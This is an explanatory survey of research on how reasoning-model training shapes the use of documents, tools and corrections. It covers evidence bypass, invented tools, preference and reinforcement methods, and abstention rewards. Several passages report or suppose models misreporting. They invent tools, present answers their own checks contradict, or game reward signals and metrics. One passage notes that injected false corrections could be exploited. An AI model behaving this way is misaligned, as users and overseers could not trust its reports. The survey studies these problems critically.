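A reasoning model can also give false evidence nearly the same weight as good evidence. In Pradhan and Goley's workplace chats, one source disagreed with the others. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the dissenting one), OLMo 3.1 Think scored 0.71 when the dissenting source's statistics were valid and 0.65 when they were impossible.

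## How training changes the use of evidence

Whether a model accepts or rejects evidence depends partly on what its training rewarded. In the reinforcement learning that produces most reasoning models, a program usually checks only the final answer. Under GRPO, a widely used method, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and each attempt's advantage is

$$A_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_N)$$

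where *R*<sub>i</sub> is the reward, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *N* is the number of attempts in the group. Some versions also divide by the spread of the rewards. Training strengthens attempts with a positive advantage and weakens those with a negative one.

Suppose a question comes with a document, and the model reads the document in two of its four attempts and answers from memory in the other two. If both sources give the right answer, all four attempts earn a reward of 1 and have an advantage of zero, so the model gets no incentive to read. If only the document is right, the attempts that used it have an advantage of +0.5 and the others −0.5, so training strengthens reading. If only the model's memory is right, the advantages are reversed, and training strengthens answering from memory. The effect of rewarding the final answer therefore depends on how often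 the two sources disagree in the training data and which one is right when they do.

### Learning to switch

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested this with small models that had learned only from games the researchers wrote. In one game, a key opens a chest 80% of the time. Some chests have changed, however, and open only with another tool, such as a hammer. If 5% of chests have changed, the probability that this one has, after the key fails *k* times, is

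$$\pi(k) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^k}$$

This gives a π of 21% after one failure and 57% after two. The hammer works with probability π and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − π), so a player with one try left should switch to the hammer once π passes 44%, which happens after the second failure.

Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two, almost exactly matching these probabilities. After training, they chose it 10% and 77% of the time. The reward therefore made them more likely to choose the better tool, which was the familiar one after one failure and the hammer after two.

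This worked only if the models already switched often enough for training to reward it. When 1 in 23 decisions after two failures in the original games was a switch, 9 of 10 training runs with small groups learned to switch. When the rate was 1 in 232 or lower, none of 90 runs did, and the models became even less likely to switch. The best predictor of whether a run would learn was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win. A run had an even chance of learning when this number was about 35. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch when the original rate was 1 in 232.

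These models had at most 85 million parameters and chose actions without writing any reasoning. But the mechanism should also apply to reasoning models. If a model almost never revises a conclusion late in its trace, training has few successful revisions to reward and may strengthen the habit of keeping the conclusion.

### Reasoning training and invented tools

A model can also avoid contradicting evidence by making up its own. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2026) gave models requests, such as finding the current time in a village, that needed a tool they didn't have. The models had no tools in one task and only an irrelevant tool in the other, with 296 requests in each. A judge model counted how often the tested model invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one instead of saying that it couldn't help.

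The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B to use tools, with and without a reasoning step before each call. They kept the data, reward and other settings the same. The last row of the table shows an attempt to repair the model trained with reasoning.

| Model | Fails with no tool (%) | Fails with an irrelevant tool (%) | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
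| Trained without reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| Trained with reasoning, then to admit missing tools | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

Training Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics problems without tools also made it invent tools more often. A separate Qwen model of the same size, trained on R1's outputs, failed 74.3% of the time when it had no tool, but it differs from Qwen2.5-7B in other ways. Qwen2.5-7B's ability to follow instructions hardly changed during the tool training, so a general decline in that ability doesn't explain the result.

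Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is associated more with the reasoning step than with reinforcement learning in general. The comparison supports this, but the model trained without reasoning also learned much less of the task, so training may have changed it less. The comparison also does not separate the effect of training from that of the length of the reasoning, because the model trained with reasoning also wrote reasoning during the test.

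Qwen3's thinking mode can be switched on and off, which isolates the effect of writing a reasoning trace. With no tool available, turning it on raised the failure rate from 4.1% to 5.4% in the 8-billion-parameter version, a difference of about four requests, and from 5.1% to 8.8% in the 32-billion-parameter version. With an irrelevant tool, the rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8% in the smaller version and from 46.6% to 50.7% in the larger one. Most of these increases are far smaller than the one from training Qwen2.5 with reasoning, which suggests that what a model learns in training matters more than whether it writes a trace during the test. This evidence is only indirect, because Qwen3 is a different model.

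The repair used preference training, which shows a model two responses to the same request and makes one more likely than the other. The preferred response admitted when the tool was missing. It used the tool when one was available, so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything. Yin and colleagues call the resulting loss of performance unavoidable, which is too strong a conclusion from one training recipe on one model. The repaired model still scored higher on the task than the original, although it also invented tools more often. When no tool was available, telling the model not to use tools it hadn't been given lowered the failure rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%.

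None of these tests included evidence that contradicted the model. They show that training can make a model act as though it had evidence when it had none, but they don't show that the model would reject a real tool result.

### Better answers, weaker response to documents

In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) directly tested models with contradicting documents. They studied on-policy distillation, in which a small student model writes a response and a larger teacher model gives probabilities for each next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student was Qwen3-4B, and both models read the same scientific papers.

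For each question, the researchers edited the fact in the paper that determined the answer, updated any other mentions of it, and changed nothing else. They checked by hand that each edited test document supported only the new answer. They then measured "evidence bypass", which is how often a model gave the same answer after the edit, counting only questions it had answered correctly from the original paper.

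| Training | Correct, original paper (%) | Correct, edited paper (%) | Bypass (%) | Abstains when evidence is deleted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 | 22.0 |
| Correct answers only | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 | 19.2 |
| Teacher's reasoning with correct answers | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 | 16.0 |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 14.4 |

A developer who looked only at the first column would choose on-policy distillation, although it made the student worst at responding to a changed document. The bypass rates have slightly different denominators because each model answered a different set of questions correctly. Bypass also rose as a share of all questions, from about 10% to 19%, so the denominators don't explain the increase.

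The increase was about 5 points on questions where the untrained student, without seeing the paper, had the weakest preference for the original answer, and 20 points where it had the strongest. Distillation therefore seems to have made existing preferences more influential. This could often improve the student's score, because its preferred answer usually agreed with the original paper.

The training runs used the same questions, number of steps and amount of supervised text, so the differences don't come from more training. They also don't depend on very long reasoning, because no response could exceed 768 tokens. But the trained student might have written more than the untrained one within that limit, since the researchers didn't give both the same prewritten reasoning trace.

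Distillation can be done without weakening the use of evidence. When Xu and colleagues showed the teacher, but not the student, which passage contained the answer, the student's accuracy rose to 60.6% on original papers and 52.6% on edited ones, and bypass fell to 14.8%. However, the method requires someone to mark the right passage for every training question.

Results from larger models also suggest that reasoning training does not generally weaken the use of documents. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared models on ConFiQA, which pairs questions with deliberately false passages. DeepSeek-R1 gave the passage's answer 74.3% of the time, compared with 58.6% for V3, which shares its base model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 38.7% of the time with thinking mode on and 36.0% with it off. On FaithEval,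 a multiple-choice test of the same ability, both reasoning versions followed the text 9 to 11 points more often than their counterparts.

### Preferring the document's answer

The most direct remedy is to train models to prefer what the document supports. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the ConFiQA dataset for this purpose. In one example, the passages describe the footballer Bobby Moore as American and Željko Komšić as the leader of the United States. The model has to name the head of state of Moore's country. The preferred response reasons from the passages to Komšić, while the rejected one reasons from real facts to Charles III.

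Let *x* be the question and passages, *y*<sub>doc</sub> the response based on the document and *y*<sub>mem</sub> the response based on memory. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -E\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{doc}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{doc}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{mem}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{mem}} \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

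Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability that it assigned before training. σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original model. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β is 1 and training makes the document-based response four times as likely and the memory-based one a quarter as likely, the difference inside σ becomes log 16 and the loss falls to 0.06.

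The table shows how often four models gave the document's answer on ConFiQA's single-fact questions. For comparison, Bi and colleagues also trained the models to imitate the document-based responses without showing them the rejected ones.

| Model | Before training (%) | After imitation (%) | After DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 61.5 | 63.2 | 92.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.8 | 36.9 | 69.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 |
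| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 |

Imitation had almost no effect, so the contrast between the two responses seems to matter. The remedy that Xu and colleagues tried for evidence bypass points the same way. They paired each question with two documents that supported different answers, and added a loss term whenever the student failed to prefer each document's answer to the other by a set margin:

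$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = \sum_{b \in \{0,1\}} \left[\, m - s(a^b \mid x^b) + s(a^{1-b} \mid x^b) \,\right]_+$$

In this formula, *x*<sup>b</sup> is the question with document *b*, *a*<sup>b</sup> is the answer that document supports, *s* is the student's average log-probability per token for an answer, and *m* is the margin. The brackets with a plus sign replace negative values with zero. A student that always gives its remembered answer can satisfy the term for one document but not for both.

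With this term, the student answered 42.7% of questions correctly from edited papers, compared with 39.2% after ordinary distillation. It lost only 0.5 points on original papers. Training on the paired documents without the term gave about 38.5% on edited papers, no better than ordinary distillation. Even with the term, the student responded less well to edited papers than it had before any distillation.

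Preference training also had drawbacks that the original evaluation did not detect. Bi and colleagues report that it did not harm the models' general abilities, because scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, hardly changed. But TruthfulQA does not give the model any documents to read. Si and colleagues found that Context-DPO raised Llama3-8B's score on ConFiQA from 58.2% to 72.9% but lowered its score on FaithEval from 52.0% to 37.5%, so the model had evidently learned something narrower than how to read documents carefully.

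A more serious problem is that every passage in this training contained a false statement, and the preferred response always accepted it. This teaches the model to treat its documents as almost perfectly reliable, which is appropriate when a user wants to know what a contract says but dangerous when the documents come from a web search. Bi and colleagues never tested whether the trained models could reject a document.

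### Reinforcement learning for faithfulness

Si and colleagues used reinforcement learning for the same goal. They had GPT-4o write 10,000 questions with passages, based on facts from the database Wikidata. Some passages stated the answer directly, while others required several steps to reach it, mixed unrelated texts, or contradicted a real fact. The model being trained wrote its reasoning, then a long answer and a short one. It earned one point if the short answer matched the passage and another for using the right format.

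In early experiments without a separate reward for the long answer, the models learned to copy bits of the passage and lost the ability to write full responses. The researchers then added a third point, which a model earned if it could work out the right short answer from its own long answer, without the passage. This is a clever way to avoid paying human graders, but a model could earn the point by putting the short answer in its long one and inventing everything else.

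The method raised Llama3-8B's average score across 11 tasks by 22.6%. The tests included both true and false passages, but the right answer always came from the passage. They therefore measure whether a model follows documents, not whether it can tell good ones from bad ones. The same is true of the paired-document method. Xu and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that it doesn't guarantee correct answers when the supplied evidence is false.

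### Learning when to reject a document

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) also uses ConFiQA, but counts the real-world answer as correct. On a question like the one about Bobby Moore, a model would earn credit for Charles III. The two methods therefore train models to respond in opposite ways to the same kind of passage.

Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble teaching a model to reject documents, because models seldom answer from memory when they are given a document. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues studied this problem of rare successes. To get around it, the researchers had the model write some answers without the document, then added the document to the prompt and rewarded the model for giving those same answers if they were correct.

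Most documents in training were helpful, so the model could still learn from the rewards to ignore its memory. The researchers therefore reduced the penalty for below-average answers from memory, sometimes to as little as 1% of its normal size. To keep the model from relying on outdated facts, they also gave correct document-based answers an extra advantage.

On ConFiQA questions whose passages contained several false facts, accuracy was 37.3% after this training, compared with 19.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning with documents. Without training, accuracy was 8.1% with the false passages and 25.8% with no passage. The researchers also tested accurate, irrelevant and self-contradicting documents, which provides much better evidence than testing false documents alone. They report no loss of accuracy when the documents were fully accurate.

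But the method can't fully solve the problem of outdated memory. If a document names a new capital city, the model may be unable to tell from the sentence or its own memory whether the capital has really moved. The training could also teach a model to reject anything that contradicts a famous fact. That would work well on ConFiQA, whose questions are about popular subjects, but it would make the model reject correct updates when such a fact changes.

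In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to reward good judgement of documents more directly. In their example, a document correctly gives 1949 as the publication date of the novel *1984*, but an answer wrongly concludes that Orwell wrote it that year. For about 93,000 sentences from answers to search queries, human annotators marked whether the documents supported the sentence, then whether it was true, and explained the second judgement. The researchers trained a reward model to make the same judgements in the same order.

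The reward model remained poor at finding false sentences. Its F1 score, which combines the share of false sentences it flagged with the share of flagged sentences that were false, was 0.34. A version trained only on whether sentences were true scored 0.32. Further training raised the score to 0.345.

Ma and colleagues then used the reward model to train Qwen2.5-32B. On 94 difficult queries, this raised the number of completely correct answers from 48 to 50. Rewarding answers that a second model preferred raised it to 53 instead, and using both rewards raised it to 59. On an easier set of 100 questions, the number rose from 66 to 84 with the first reward, 76 with the second and 86 with both. The results don't separate accurate documents from misleading ones, so the gains may have little to do with rejecting bad evidence. The method is also expensive, because annotators often have to research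 whether a sentence is true.

### Rewarding the use of tool results

*Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) proposes a reward that depends on how an agent working with images uses each tool result. A teacher model studies the agent's practice runs and lists the steps each problem requires. Each step consists of a question, a tool that could answer it, and the information the agent should find in the output. The agent earns credit if it looks for the right thing before the call and extracts the right information afterwards. RecaLLM's reward for copying the right evidence has a similar purpose.

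This would address a weakness of final-answer rewards, which give full credit to an agent that ignores a tool and guesses correctly. But the agent could still state the information and then not use it. The method also penalises repeated calls for the same information, which saves time but could discourage an agent from checking a suspicious result. If the tools were always accurate in training, the agent would never practise rejecting a false output. A fair test would include broken tools and measure how often the agent ignores correct outputs and how often it accepts false ones.

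### Imitating a Bayesian reasoner

Another approach is to show the model how far each piece of evidence should move its beliefs. Qiu, Sha and colleagues call this Bayesian teaching. In their task, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a user over five rounds. The flights differ in price, duration, departure time and number of stops, and the assistant doesn't know how much the user cares about each. After every recommendation, it learns which flight the user preferred. An ideal assistant updates its beliefs about the user's preferences, θ, by Bayes' rule:

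$$P(\theta \mid D_i) \propto P(c_i \mid O_i, \theta) \, P(\theta \mid D_{i-1})$$

where *O*<sub>i</sub> is the set of flights in round *i*, *c*<sub>i</sub> is the user's choice, and *D*<sub>i</sub> is everything the assistant has observed so far.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares two models based on Gemma-2 9B. One was trained to imitate an ideal assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones, and the other to give the user's true choice every time. The first model agreed with the ideal assistant's recommendations 84% of the time, and the second 69%. Before training, agreement was close to chance (33%).

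Training a model to imitate an ideal assistant, mistakes included, works better than training it on correct answers. A likely reason is that early in a conversation, the correct choice often depends on preferences the user hasn't revealed yet. Training on that choice rewards lucky guesses and penalizes sensible ones, whereas the ideal assistant's recommendation always follows from the evidence so far.

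The 84% figure favors the model trained on the ideal assistant because it measures agreement with that assistant. The models' mistakes are more informative. When the model trained on the ideal assistant was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the ideal assistant's second choice and 17% to its last. When the other model was wrong, it gave them 48% and 26%. Tsvilodub and colleagues also found that the second model's internal activations held more information about the user's preferences than its recommendations reflected, so a model can extract relevant evidence without acting on it.

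The experiments also included some random user choices, which gave the models misleading evidence. One random choice made no significant difference to agreement with the ideal assistant, but three lowered it for both models. This is a fairer test than one where the evidence is always good. However, the models had no stored knowledge about the users and no long trace defending an earlier conclusion. The method also requires calculating the ideal answer, which is feasible for flight preferences but much harder for a web search.

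### Learning to stop

A model sometimes keeps going even when its own checks contradict its answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng et al., 2026) studied puzzles in which a model must make a target number from a given set of numbers. In one example, a Qwen3 model trying to reach 151 presented one expression after another as its final answer, although its own calculations showed that they didn't equal 151.

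A normal reward scores an admission of failure the same as a wrong answer, so the model can't lower its score by guessing. Guan and colleagues instead gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of success then scores an average of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, when it attempts the problem. This average is negative when *p* is below 50%, so the model should refuse in those cases.

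The models rarely refused on their own, so there were few refusals to reward. The researchers therefore took each failed attempt, replaced its ending with an admission of failure and a summary of progress, and added the result to the training data. The table compares this method with ordinary reinforcement learning. The models were not trained on Sudoku under either method.

| Model and training | Number puzzles: correct (%) | Number puzzles: refused (%) | Sudoku: correct (%) | Sudoku: refused (%) |
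|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 59.7 | 13.9 | 46.9 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 64.1 | 0.3 | 43.3 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, new method | 61.0 | 37.2 | 46.3 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, no further training | 63.3 | 7.9 | 50.8 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, ordinary | 56.4 | 2.2 | 43.6 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, new method | 67.3 | 32.5 | 44.9 | 38.9 |

The new method cut Qwen3-8B's wrong answers on the number puzzles from about 26% to 2%. Ordinary training nearly eliminated refusals on these puzzles, much as training with reasoning led Qwen2.5 to invent tools instead of reporting that it had none. The new method lowered the larger model's accuracy on Sudoku by six points. It also lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 0.8 points on AIME problems and 1.5 points on difficult science questions, but shortened its responses by 16% and 25%, respectively.

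These experiments involved no documents or tools, so they don't test how a model weighs true and false evidence. Giving up also differs from changing one's mind. A model that refused whenever a document contradicted it would never accept a false claim, but it also wouldn't learn from correct ones. After training, the model honestly reported that it had found no solution to the puzzle with target 151, although one existed.

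### Training on interruptions

Wu and colleagues, who inserted corrections into reasoning traces, suggest training models on simulated interruptions. A developer could stop the model at a random point, insert a correction, and reward the right answer to the corrected question. But if every correction in training were true, the model would do best by accepting anything inserted there, and an attacker could exploit this.

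The training would therefore also need to include false corrections and a reliable sign of who sent each correction, such as a marker that only the scaffold can insert.

A model could also learn to write vaguely until the usual moment of interruption and then start working on the problem. Varying the timing of interruptions, leaving some runs uninterrupted and limiting the length of the trace would make this strategy less effective. If the model almost never uses very late corrections successfully, training has few successes to reinforce, so a developer might have to begin with early corrections and move them later in the trace.

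Wu and colleagues also suggest penalising self-doubt. A model could avoid the penalty by no longer writing that it doubts the correction, yet still ignore the correction. The penalty would then remove a useful warning from the trace without improving the answer.

### Training on the Martingale Score

He et al. used the Martingale Score to measure belief entrenchment, but a developer could also try to train a model towards a score of zero. The easiest way for the model to reach zero is never to change a belief, which is the stubbornness that the training should remove. A model that starts at 80% confidence and stays there whatever it reads has no updates to predict. Random changes unrelated to the starting belief would also give a score near zero.

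Adding a reward for accurate probabilities, such as a low Brier score, would penalise both tricks whenever useful evidence arrived. But the model could still do most of its reasoning before first stating a belief, leaving little for the score to measure. And if another model estimates the beliefs from the text, the trained model could learn to write text that makes those estimates wrong.

The score is also a poor measure of a single trace, because it is a slope fitted to many. In the earlier example of a reasoner looking for a clue, a belief of 80% should usually rise, so punishing each rise from a high starting point would usually punish correct reasoning. A developer would have to calculate the score over large batches of questions, including some where the new evidence is true and some where it is false.
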